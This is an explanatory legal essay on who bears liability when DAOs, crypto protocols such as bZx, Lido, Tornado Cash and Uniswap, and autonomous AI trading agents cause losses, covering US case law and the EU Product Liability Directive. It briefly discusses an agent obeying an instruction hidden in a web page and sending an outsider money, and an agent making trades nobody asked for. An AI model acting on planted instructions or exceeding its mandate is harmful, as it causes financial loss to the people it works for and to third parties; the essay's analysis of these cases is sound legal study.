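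In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California ruled on whether the victims' claim could go ahead. Nineteen users, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each and $1.7 million in total, sued on behalf of everyone affected. The DAO had already voted for a compensation plan that included "debt tokens", which it would gradually buy back. The plaintiffs alleged that full repayment on those terms would take thousands of years.

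The plaintiffs sued for negligence. California law does not usually allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, but it makes an exception where the two sides have a "special relationship". The court found such a relationship plausible, partly because bZx existed to serve people like the plaintiffs. Another attack was also foreseeable, since hackers had already struck bZx three times in 2020, with losses of about $9 million. The protocol's creators had allegedly told users that they would never have to worry about hackers. The protection on Ethereum also suggested that the DAO knew how to protect the protocol but had not done so everywhere.

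The defendants replied that bZx was "non-custodial", meaning that users kept control of their own assets. The court thought this distinction meaningless when a thief with one developer's keys could take those assets. Someone sued over a supposedly autonomous agent could well make the same argument, and the same answer would apply if a single employee's key could empty the agent's wallet. The theft also shows that a vote may transfer less control than it appears to. The CFTC said the DAO controlled all the keys, and the DAO did have the authority to decide how people used them. But if the plaintiffs were right, one developer could in practice move all the money on two blockchains without anyone else's approval.

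#### Why token holders could be partners

The developer probably did not have $55 million, so the plaintiffs needed other people to share the debt. They argued that the DAO was a general partnership, the default form of a business that several people own together. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership", unless they set up a formal entity such as a company.

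The defendants disputed that token holders were co-owners, but did not seriously dispute that the DAO involved more than one person or operated for profit. They argued that token holders could vote on only a narrow range of settings and had never agreed to share profits, let alone losses. The court answered that a partner may control only part of a business. Holders could propose spending and hiring, and could vote to distribute the treasury among themselves, much as a company pays dividends. Under an old California rule, people who agree to divide profits implicitly agree to divide losses too, unless they say otherwise.

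The defendants also warned that giving every BZRX token holder unlimited personal liability would be a "radical expansion" of partnership law. The court was unsympathetic, largely because of how the DAO came about. An LLC had previously run bZx. The founders gave up its limited liability when they could have registered the DAO as an LLC too, and Kistner's remarks on the public call suggested their reason.

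The court therefore treated anyone holding a BZRX token as a partner, and asked only whether the complaint supported an inference that each defendant held some. Kistner and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, stayed in the case. The court dismissed the claims against bZeroX, which had built the protocol, and Leveragebox, which operated one of its trading products, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that either company held tokens or shared in the DAO's management or profits. It also dismissed the claims against Bean, although it accepted that he plausibly held tokens.

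Partnership law thus covered investors who may never have touched the code, but not a company that ran part of the product. The trading agent's key holders would be in a similar position to Leveragebox. If they hold no tokens and take no profit, a victim could not hold them liable as partners and would have to prove that they were negligent themselves.

All of this depended on allegations that the court had to accept as true in March 2023. Despite its alarming title, the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible*, explains that the court had not found anyone liable.

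### Lido and the investors who took part

In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits on the same federal court as Orrick, ruled more narrowly. Lido DAO runs a service for staking, in which owners of ether pledge it to help confirm transactions on Ethereum and earn rewards. Lido pools many people's ether and keeps a percentage. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's governance tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss about a month later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* reports that he sued the DAO and four venture-capital investors for selling unregistered securities, although none of them had sold him the tokens directly.

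A company called Dolphin CL argued in court that Lido was just software running without human management. Judge Chhabria did not accept this, because Lido allegedly had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 people, which were "the actions of an entity run by people". He found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership and left the question of exactly who its members were until there was evidence to examine.

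Even so, Judge Chhabria had to decide which investors could be partners. He let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly proceed because they had plausibly taken an active part in management or intended to. He looked at how many tokens each had bought, since more tokens meant more votes, and at public statements about their role. Some had talked about helping Lido with their experience of start-ups. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures, another investor, because Samuels had not alleged that it had taken part in governance or said it would.

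The three investors' liability depended on the partnership's. They had not necessarily solicited Samuels, and being a partner does not by itself make someone a seller of securities. But if the partnership had unlawfully sold the tokens, the partners would owe its debt under state law. Mersinger had objected to roughly the same step when the CFTC took it. The important difference is that here a private investor was claiming compensation, rather than a government imposing a penalty.

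Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the standard is too easy to meet at this stage, because an investor cannot disprove an alleged intention until the case reaches the evidence stage, and many defendants settle before then. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, objects that Samuels did not claim that every token holder was a partner, even though every token carried a vote. If the right to vote gives someone a share in management, it is hard to say why large investors should be partners and small ones should not.

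### Holding, voting and taking part

The three approaches would reach different people among the trading agent's token holders, only a minority of whom voted on the higher daily limit.

| What makes a holder responsible | Where it comes from | Which of the agent's token holders it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a token | Sarcuni; Orrick's 2022 ruling took a similar view of who belongs to a DAO | All of them, including the majority who did not vote |
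| Voting | The CFTC's settlement with the founders | Those who voted, including any who opposed the higher limit |
| Taking an active part in management | Samuels v. Lido | Perhaps the people who proposed the higher limit or campaigned for it |

None of the three distinguishes between a careful vote and a reckless one. Under the Lido approach, someone who argued publicly against the higher limit could be worse off than someone who forgot about the vote, because arguing counts as taking an active part. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, regard the boundaries as unsettled and think courts have left room to treat every holder as a partner. Robot's dismissal suggests that not every holder is one, though a judge who followed Sarcuni would probably have asked only whether Robot held tokens.

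The agent's token holders have one defence that bZx's lacked. A partnership requires co-owners of a business. BZRX holders could vote to pay themselves from the treasury, whereas the agent's token holders vote only on a spending limit and receive no payout. They may hope that their tokens will rise in price, but people who own collectibles hope for the same without being in business together. A court might well find that the token holders are not running a business together. It would then have to ask whether they had been negligent in voting for the limit, which would be difficult to prove against any one of them.

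### What a holder of 0.1% would owe

If a court did find a partnership, however, the victims could demand the whole $55 million loss from someone who held 0.1% of the votes in bZx at the time of the theft, because partners are jointly and severally liable. If the partners instead divided the loss in proportion to their tokens, this holder's share would be $55,000. The 19 named plaintiffs alone could demand $1.7 million from the holder, whose proportionate share of their claims would be $1,700.

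In practice the holder would have some protection. California law generally makes creditors try to collect from the partnership's property, here the treasury, before a partner's. A partner who has paid too much can usually recover the excess from the others, but token holders are often anonymous and spread around the world. If our holder paid the $1.7 million and could find only nine others with equal stakes and enough money, each of the ten would bear $170,000, a hundred times what they would owe in proportion to their tokens.

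The threshold for membership also affects how much each member owes. If only voters are members, and holders of a fifth of the tokens voted, a voter with 0.1% of all tokens would have 0.5% of the votes cast. That voter's proportionate share of the theft would rise from $55,000 to $275,000, because non-voters would no longer bear any of it. Under the Lido approach, someone with such a small stake who never spoke up would probably owe nothing.

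The date of purchase also matters. Goldman worries that someone who buys a token on an exchange might take on unlimited old debts. California's partnership statute makes this less likely, since a new partner is not personally liable for debts the partnership incurred before they joined. Someone who bought BZRX the week after the theft should therefore be safe from claims over that theft, but could still face claims over a later one.

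Whatever the exact sum, it has little to do with control, since the victims could demand the same amount from a holder with 0.1% of the votes as from one with a majority. This is easier to defend in an ordinary partnership, where partners choose each other and can monitor the business, than among holders of a token that anyone can buy, who do neither. But the users who lost their money had even less say in how the developers stored the keys than token holders did.

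### Whether liability deters voting, and what a legal wrapper changes

Mersinger's main practical objection was that if voting makes people liable, they will stop voting, including those who want the DAO to obey the law. This is a serious problem if a DAO relies on votes to keep its software safe. A holder who thinks the trading agent's limit is too high would be safer staying silent. Lower turnout would also make takeovers like the one at Build Finance DAO easier.

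The wider rule in Sarcuni avoids this problem, because a token holder who is liable anyway loses nothing by voting and may prevent a loss. It instead discourages people from holding tokens, especially those with assets worth suing for, who may have the most reason to supervise the DAO. The Lido approach perhaps has its oddest effect on professional investors. A firm with money and experience is well placed to notice a dangerous proposal, but Robot escaped because the plaintiff could not point to its involvement in governance.

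Defenders of these rulings can answer that token holders have an easy way to avoid personal liability, because a DAO can register as a limited-liability entity, which people in the industry call a legal wrapper. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets DAOs operate as LLCs, and according to Gray it was the first state to do so. By the spring of 2023, Tennessee and Utah had also enacted laws that limit DAO liability, as Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes. With a wrapper, victims can normally collect from the DAO's assets but not from its members, and somebody has the authority to answer a lawsuit.

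Lawyers suggest other precautions for DAOs that have not registered. Goodwin advises large holders to own and vote their tokens through a company or foundation. Matsumura and Hopkins recommend insurance, including a product that their own firm, Fenwick, developed to cover investors and voters as well as managers.

A wrapper would considerably weaken the objection about voting, but the bZx case shows its limits. bZeroX was an LLC, and the CFTC still held Bean and Kistner personally responsible for what it did, because they controlled it and, in the agency's view, had not acted in good faith. Members of an LLC also remain liable for their own negligence, so a developer who leaves the keys to $55 million on a poorly protected computer could still be sued. A wrapper most benefits members with little power, which seems fair, since they could have done little to prevent the harm.

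Victims can be left with their losses under either structure. A general partnership gives them too many people to sue, and a wrapper may not have enough money to pay them, because registering an LLC does not by itself fund it. If the trading agent's token holders had formed an LLC with an empty account, the outsiders who lost $5 million could have won a lawsuit against it but collected nothing from it.

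## Tornado Cash and Uniswap: developers of software they may no longer control

A legal wrapper limits the liability of the people behind a protocol but leaves them in control of it. The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital money came from, gave up the power to change or turn off the central part of their software. A federal appeals court later held that the US government could not put that part on its sanctions list, because nobody could own it. A jury nevertheless convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The developers of Uniswap, an exchange on which swindlers sold worthless tokens, faced only civil claims from the buyers and defeated all of them.

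### What the developers of Tornado Cash could change

Payments on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so anyone who learns which address belongs to you can see what you own and whom you pay. Tornado Cash, which Storm, Roman Semenov, Alexey Pertsev and others launched in 2019, makes payments harder to trace. The appeals judge Don Willett explained how it works in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). A user sends a fixed amount, say 100 ether, to a smart contract called a pool and receives a secret code. Anyone with the code can later withdraw 100 ether to a new address. An observer cannot easily tell whose money is leaving if five people have each deposited 100 ether, but the pool hides nothing if only one person has.

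People used Tornado Cash for both good and bad reasons. Tyler Almeida used it to donate money to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, used it to launder stolen money.

At first the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 contracts, including the pools, became immutable, so nobody can alter or remove them. Other parts of the service could still be changed.

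| Part | What it did | Who could change it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held deposits and paid out withdrawals | Nobody |
| Relayers | Paid the network's fee on a withdrawal, so that the new address did not need traceable money in it | The outsiders who ran them, each for their own service |
| Relayer registry | Listed relayers and collected fees for holders of the governance token, TORN, who had locked up their tokens | The DAO, by vote |
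| Website | Gave ordinary users an easy way to reach the pools | The developers, according to prosecutors |

The developers had set up the DAO after the ceremony. Its members could vote on new projects and optional features, but no vote could affect a pool.

Nobody can repair an immutable contract either. When attackers struck bZx in 2020, its founders paused trading and patched the code. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, warned that today's computers could attack the type of cryptography Tornado Cash relies on. The foundation urged users to withdraw their money, as Abrams reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026), but could suggest little else because nobody could patch the pools.

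### Why the pools fell outside the sanctions power

In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposed sanctions barring Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. The sanctions list included its website and 37 smart contracts. OFAC claimed that North Korean hackers used the software, but not that North Korea owned it. Almeida and five other users sued.

The sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the immutable contracts were not property. Judge Willett wrote that property has to be something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone from using these contracts, and the North Korean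 hackers could still withdraw their money even after the sanctions took effect.

The Treasury pointed out that its regulations count contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and the pools had nobody on the other side. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. But a vending machine's owner can restock it, move it or turn it off, and Tornado Cash could not "unplug" the pools. Willett also thought the pools were not a service, because a service involves human effort. He thought they were more like a tool used to perform a service, since they did nothing until a user made a deposit or entered a code.

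The decision protected the immutable contracts only from OFAC's power to impose sanctions. The court did not decide whether the DAO was an entity that OFAC could sanction, and it had no reason to consider whether the developers had committed a crime. Willett conceded that uncontrollable technology could do real damage outside OFAC's reach, but thought that only Congress could change that. OFAC lifted all its Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

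Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes contracts that an operator can modify from contracts that nobody can. Developers who keep the power to fix their software may also leave it open to sanctions, which creates an awkward incentive to give up that power. Most AI agents are like the modifiable contracts, since somebody can still switch them off.

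### The case against Roman Storm

Federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023, alleging that they had helped criminals launder more than $1 billion. After a four-week trial of Storm alone, the jury reached a verdict on only one of three counts on 6 August 2025, as Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* reports:

- Conspiracy to commit money laundering: the jury could not agree.
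- Conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business: guilty.
- Conspiracy to violate US sanctions: the jury could not agree.

The prosecution relied heavily on the parts of Tornado Cash that people could still change. In April 2022, after the Treasury tied a blockchain address to the Lazarus Group, the developers added a filter to the website to refuse deposits from sanctioned addresses. Prosecutors alleged that the developers knew the filter would not work, because a hacker could move the money to another address first. Storm's side could answer that a better filter would not have stopped anyone from going directly to the pools.

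#### Whether the crime requires control of customers' money

Storm had tried to get the charges dismissed before trial. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), he argued that Tornado Cash was not a money transmitter because users kept "total independent control" of their funds and the service charged them no transfer fee.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges against Storm in September 2024. Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* explains that she held that the criminal statute requires a defendant to have played some role in transferring funds, but not to have controlled them. The statute's wording supports her, since it defines money transmitting to include transferring funds for the public "by any and all means" and does not mention control. She also rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected Storm as a mere coder, reasoning that it does not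 protect what code does when it runs. Coin Center, an advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting Storm, objected in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* that Failla had chosen inconsistently between overlapping laws.

The argument over control became less important to the case in May 2025. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* lists the three ways to break the statute: operating without a required state licence, failing to register with the Treasury, and transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime or is intended for it. Prosecutors had charged Storm with the last two. They dropped the failure to register after Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to change their approach to digital assets (Raymond and Akbari, 2025, *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*). The remaining allegation was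 that Storm had conspired to transmit money he knew came from crime or was intended for it.

The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, warned the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. That seems exaggerated, since a developer who knows nothing of any crime would not fit the remaining theory. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether this one relied on the website, the relayers, the pools or all of them together. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that publishing immutable code is enough to convict.

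#### Where the case stands

In September 2025, Storm asked Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. His main argument, according to the DeFi Education Fund, was that failing to prevent a bad act is different from agreeing to assist it. Failla heard the motion in April 2026. That month, Storm's lawyers pointed her to a new Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music.

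Prosecutors want to try Storm again on the two undecided counts, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. In late August 2026, Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027 but had still not ruled on whether to acquit him, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm has complained of a double standard because Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

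A Dutch court gave less weight to the code's immutability. In May 2024 it convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. It reasoned that Tornado Cash's makers were responsible for how it worked because they had designed it to work that way. Pertsev appealed.

### Total independent control and the two-of-three wallet

Storm's phrase came from May 2019 guidance from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another part of the Treasury. The guidance explains which digital-currency businesses are money transmitters and so must register, run anti-money-laundering checks and report suspicious transactions. To classify a wallet provider, FinCEN looks at who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain, and whether the provider has total independent control over the money. An exchange that keeps its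 customers' keys has that control, but a firm that only writes wallet software does not.

Some wallets need two of three signatures to make a payment. In that case the answer depends on who has the keys.

| How the three keys are divided | Who can move the money | Who has total independent control |
|---|---|---|
| Three unconnected people have one each | Any two of them together | Nobody |
| Customer has two, wallet company has one | Customer, without the company | Customer |
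| Wallet company has two, customer has one | Company, without the customer | Wallet company |
| Customer, wallet company and a backup firm have one each | Any two of them together | Nobody |

Only the company with two keys looks like a money transmitter. Coin Center, which welcomed the guidance, quotes FinCEN's view that someone who only adds a second signature at the owner's request lacks total independent control. The table covers only key holders who are independent of each other. Under FinCEN's rules, a "person" can be an unincorporated group, so three friends who run a wallet together as a business might count as one person with all three keys.

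Pausing the trading agent also takes two of three signatures, but the pause keys cannot move money, so their holders would fall outside FinCEN's test even if they always acted together. That makes sense for a rule about money laundering, where the danger is that a business passes dirty money along. But the test would be a poor way to decide who should have stopped the agent that Sunday, because it doesn't cover the power to stop a payment.

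The company that deployed the agent is a harder case. It has a key that can spend the fund's money, but the token holders cap the daily amount and two key holders can freeze the wallet, so on a literal reading of the rules its control is not total. FinCEN would probably reject that reading, since any business could then escape the rules by giving friends the power to freeze its wallet.

FinCEN's guidance also treats someone who accepts customers' money and sends it on anonymously as a money transmitter, but not someone who only supplies the software for doing so. Each side in Storm's case could find support in this distinction. The pools look like software that people use for themselves, but together with a website and a network of paid relayers, they look more like a service.

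### The proposed protection for non-controlling developers

FinCEN can withdraw its guidance, and Failla did not think the criminal statute contained a control test, so the industry wants Congress to write one. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act in January 2026, and the CLARITY Act, which stalled in September, includes a version of that bill.

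The bill would protect a "non-controlling developer or provider". To qualify, a developer must have neither the legal right nor the practical ability to carry out transactions with users' assets without somebody else's approval. A company that manages customers' money under contract has the legal right, so it does not qualify even if it never uses that right. A programmer who secretly keeps a copy of customers' keys has the practical ability, so does not qualify either. A developer with neither would not count as a money transmitter for publishing software, maintaining it or helping people look after their own assets.

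Someone with one key to a two-of-three wallet would normally qualify for the exemption, as under FinCEN's test. Storm probably would too, since he could not move the money in the pools, and his influence over the website would not count against him. If the bill had been law, he would have had a strong defense to the only count on which the jury convicted him. It would not have helped him with the laundering and sanctions charges, which do not depend on whether Tornado Cash was a money transmitter. The sheriffs who opposed the CLARITY Act have a fair point about this approach, because developers can qualify for the exemption by designing software so that they cannot intervene in it.

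Among the trading agent's suppliers, the small software firm would probably be non-controlling, since it cannot sign a trade and the company decides when to install its updates. The answer might change if updates installed automatically. The firm could then send out a version that transferred the fund's money to any account the firm chose, which comes close to being able to carry out transactions without anyone's approval. The bill's definition does not clearly address whether this power to control money through updates counts.

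### Uniswap and the scam tokens

Failla also decided the leading case on whether developers must compensate the victims of people who misuse their code. The case concerned Uniswap, a set of smart contracts for exchanging one token for another. Anyone can open a trading pool by depositing a pair of tokens. In the version that made Uniswap popular, the contract sets the price by keeping the product of the two quantities constant. For example, a pool with 100 ether and 200,000 Dai has a product of 20 million. If a trader takes out 10 ether, leaving 90, the pool must end up with about 222,222 Dai, so the trader pays about 22,222 Dai plus a small fee.

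Because nobody has to approve a new token, a swindler can create one, pair it with ether in a pool, and promote it online. Once enough buyers have exchanged ether for the token, the swindler withdraws the ether and disappears. Nessa Risley and five other named plaintiffs said they lost money in this and similar schemes. They could not identify the swindlers, so in 2022 they sued Universal Navigation, the company behind Uniswap, along with its chief executive, Hayden Adams, and investors including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz.

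The plaintiffs sued under two federal securities laws, one that lets a party cancel an unlawful contract and get its money back, and another that makes sellers of unregistered securities repay buyers. Failla rejected both claims in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* in 2023. Uniswap's contracts performed the same exchange for every pair of tokens and worked lawfully for most of them. The fraud was in the tokens, which other people had written. She compared the claims to suing the developer of a self-driving car because a bank robber used the car. In her view, it "defies logic" to make the person who drafted a platform's code answer for a stranger's misuse of it. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) notes that she accepted that the losses were real but thought any remedy would have to come from Congress.

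The Second Circuit agreed on the federal claims in February 2025. It called the smart contracts "collateral" to the scams and found that the defendants had never held title to the tokens. It also found that Adams's promotion of Uniswap on social media was too remote from any particular purchase to count as soliciting it. The decision, *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*, was a summary order with no precedential effect, so later courts may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

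The appeals court also revived the plaintiffs' state-law claims on procedural grounds. Failla had declined to hear them once the federal claims were gone, but Mondaq's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal Of Federal Securities Law Claims* explains that the class action was large enough to belong in federal court anyway. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims* reports that she dismissed the state claims too on 2 March 2026. The plaintiffs had argued that Uniswap aided the fraud by bringing buyers and sellers together, but Failla held that offering a platform does not amount to substantial assistance, according to The Block's *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action*.

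Failla, the judge in both cases, sent Storm to trial but dismissed the claims against Uniswap's developers because the two cases required proof of different things. Storm's prosecutors alleged that he knew he was handling criminals' money and agreed to keep doing it, and before trial Failla had to assume they could prove it. The Uniswap plaintiffs had to show that the defendants sold them the tokens, were party to an unlawful contract or substantially helped the fraud, and writing the exchange's code did not amount to any of these.

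### Whether an agent that adapts is neutral code

None of these judges had to consider software that chooses its own actions, but their reasoning suggests when developers could justifiably call an AI agent a neutral tool and when they could not.

Adapting to circumstances doesn't by itself make software less neutral. A Uniswap pool changes its price after every trade, but it uses a formula that anyone can check in advance, whereas not even the model provider can reliably predict what an agent will do. Perhaps a more important difference is who chooses the trades. A Uniswap trader chooses the token, the amount and the moment, and the contract carries out the exchange. The company that deployed the trading agent chose only a goal, and the agent chose the trades.

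Uniswap's defence worked because somebody else had committed the fraud. Failla's self-driving car analogy shows the limits of that defence. One of her examples was a person using the car for a robbery, but the other, a traffic violation, is less helpful to developers. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the passenger has not misused it, so British law holds the manufacturer or software developer responsible instead. The agent's Sunday trades are more like the red light than the robbery, since nobody asked for them and there is no fraudster to blame.

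People sometimes use an agent to do wrong. If a deployer tells an agent to invent a scam token and advertise it, the deployer is the swindler, and the firm that wrote the agent's software could reasonably rely on Failla's reasoning. A provider that rents out the model would have a weaker defense under that reasoning, because it can cut off the customer. By contrast, Uniswap's company could not stop people from trading a token through the contracts, even though it could hide the token from its own website, as it did with about 100 tokens in July 2021.

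The case is harder when an outsider hides an instruction in a web page, and the agent reads it and sends the outsider money. Much as in Risley, there is a thief to blame. But Uniswap's contracts worked as they should have in each trade, whereas this agent obeyed someone who had no authority over it. The victim would complain that the agent was badly made, and the plaintiffs in Risley did not persuade the court that this was true of Uniswap's contracts.

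Van Loon might help developers somewhat. If a service requires human effort, as Willett thought, then even an agent that manages a fund for months is only a tool. But an agent goes from one step to the next by itself, and Willett stressed that the pools did nothing until a user prompted them. He was also interpreting a sanctions regulation, and a court deciding who pays for a $5 million loss has little reason to adopt the same definition of a service.

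Even if a developer cannot call its agent neutral, the victims would still have to prove carelessness, or whatever else their claim requires, to hold it liable. The trading agent's model provider and the small software firm both sold parts for general use, and neither knew about the trades until it was too late, so their conduct was very different from what prosecutors alleged about Storm.

A developer can use Uniswap's defence without giving up control of the software. Failla's reasoning depended mainly on who had committed the fraud. Under her approach, a developer could keep the ability to repair an AI agent or shut it down and still argue that a customer who used it to steal should answer for the theft. Willett's reasoning applies only to software that nobody can change, so a developer who wanted its benefit for an AI agent would have to build one that nobody could stop.

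## Product liability: who counts as the maker of an agent

A developer accused of negligence can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. In European Union product liability law, that is no defence. The manufacturer of a defective product has to pay for certain kinds of harm however careful it was. The old rules, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product at all. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive, treats it as one if it first goes on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which would have left anything launched on that exact day under neither the new rules nor the old ones. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

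The directive also defines a manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that has control stays responsible for longer. Developers therefore have some reason to give up control, as they do under the Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, but they gain much less from doing so under the directive.

### Manufacturers and component makers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. This includes a business that develops a product for its own use. The directive's recitals, which explain its articles, include AI providers among the manufacturers and treat software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A bank that buys an agent from a software firm and offers it to customers under the bank's brand is therefore a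 manufacturer, even if nobody at the bank wrote any of the code.

Most agents contain parts from several suppliers. If a defective part makes the whole agent defective, the victim can claim from the part's maker as well as the agent's. A digital service counts as a part if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. One example in the recitals is live traffic data in a navigation system. A model that an agent calls over the internet seems to fit this description easily.

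An agent's manufacturer is liable for a part only if it supplied the part, built it in, or agreed to someone else doing either. Making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement, and neither does recommending certain brands. This matters because many agents accept third-party tools. If a user connects a third-party calendar tool through a standard interface, the developer probably has not agreed to it, and anyone harmed by a fault in the tool would have to claim against its maker. If the developer advertises the tool as a feature of the agent, the developer is liable as well.

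A component maker has its own defence if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that product's manufacturer gave it. Model providers will presumably use this defence often. A provider could argue that its model was safe for answering questions and became dangerous only when somebody gave it a company's passwords. But courts also have to consider how a product can foreseeably interact with other products, and a provider that advertises its model for building agents can foresee that customers will add tools.

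Manufacturers responsible for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, and divide the cost among themselves under national law. No contract can limit what they owe the victim. But a manufacturer that uses a small supplier's software can agree in advance not to recover the money from that supplier. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as an American developer might be, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

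### Control after release

The maker of a kettle can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the kettle went on sale, but software makers often cannot use this defence. Under the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else. While it has that control, the manufacturer is liable for later defects caused by its software, by a connected service it supplied or approved, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

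The test is the ability to update, so a firm that could send out a fix but never does is still in control. That is closer to the Ninth Circuit's view of control persons in securities law than to the Eighth Circuit's, which requires a defendant to have used its power. The small firm that wrote the trading agent's software would be in control under this test, even though the company decides when to install updates. But the firm would not be liable for failing to supply a security fix if it had issued one and the company ignored it. The directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but a manufacturer that chooses not to must pay for any injuries that result.

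A rented model never leaves its provider's control in this sense. Published weights are a less clear case, because the provider can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

A commercial developer that made its software impossible to change, as Tornado Cash's developers did with the pools, would avoid responsibility for defects that arose later, but it would still be liable for any flaw present at release. Many of an agent's flaws come from its training or design, so they are already present then.

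Control also affects a manufacturer's defence that a defect could not have been discovered. The defence applies if the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, not just the manufacturer's own, could not have revealed the defect. While the product remains within the manufacturer's control, knowledge that emerges after release counts too. Suppose a manufacturer launches an agent in January, researchers publish a new way to trick agents in March, and a criminal uses it in June. If the manufacturer could have updated the agent between March and June, it cannot plead that the trick was unknown at launch.

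A manufacturer gains little by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. According to the recitals of the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. But a recital only guides courts in reading the articles, and under the articles the manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective.

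### What makes an agent defective, and how a victim proves it

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must take into account foreseeable carelessness by users and the product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes would not protect the manufacturer.

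A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness, and an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page is a natural case. If the agent was less secure than the public could expect, its manufacturer would owe the victim full compensation for any harm the directive covers, even though a criminal wrote the instruction. The directive is more generous to victims here than the US law that Uniswap's developers relied on.

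It is much harder to know how safe the public can expect an agent to be. Suppose a household agent wrongly deletes a family's photographs once in every 100,000 tasks, while a person doing the same work would do so three times in 100,000. The agent has a better overall record than a person, but in the task that went wrong it failed at something very simple. The directive does not specify which of these should decide the matter, and courts could reasonably use either. The family would probably argue that the deletion was an "obvious malfunction", like a glass bottle exploding in normal use, which would make the directive's rules on proof relevant.

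A victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which may include documents that it has to compile for the purpose. The court then makes certain presumptions in the victim's favour:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
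- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect, or the link, is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The one based on complexity will probably matter most for agents, since even their makers often cannot explain why an agent took a particular step. Under the recitals, the victim does not have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. Having to prove only that something is likely helps victims in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability.

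### Losses the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only human beings can receive compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used even partly for work, and pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property.

The outsiders who lost $5 million to the trading agent would therefore get nothing under the directive, however defective the agent was. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an agent under its own brand has to pay for harm to people without proof of fault, but the directive does not make it repay lost money. ActuIA also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. Agents mostly handle money, messages and business records, so the directive probably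 does not cover most of the harm they do now. National contract and negligence law still applies, but the victim usually has to prove a broken promise or fault.

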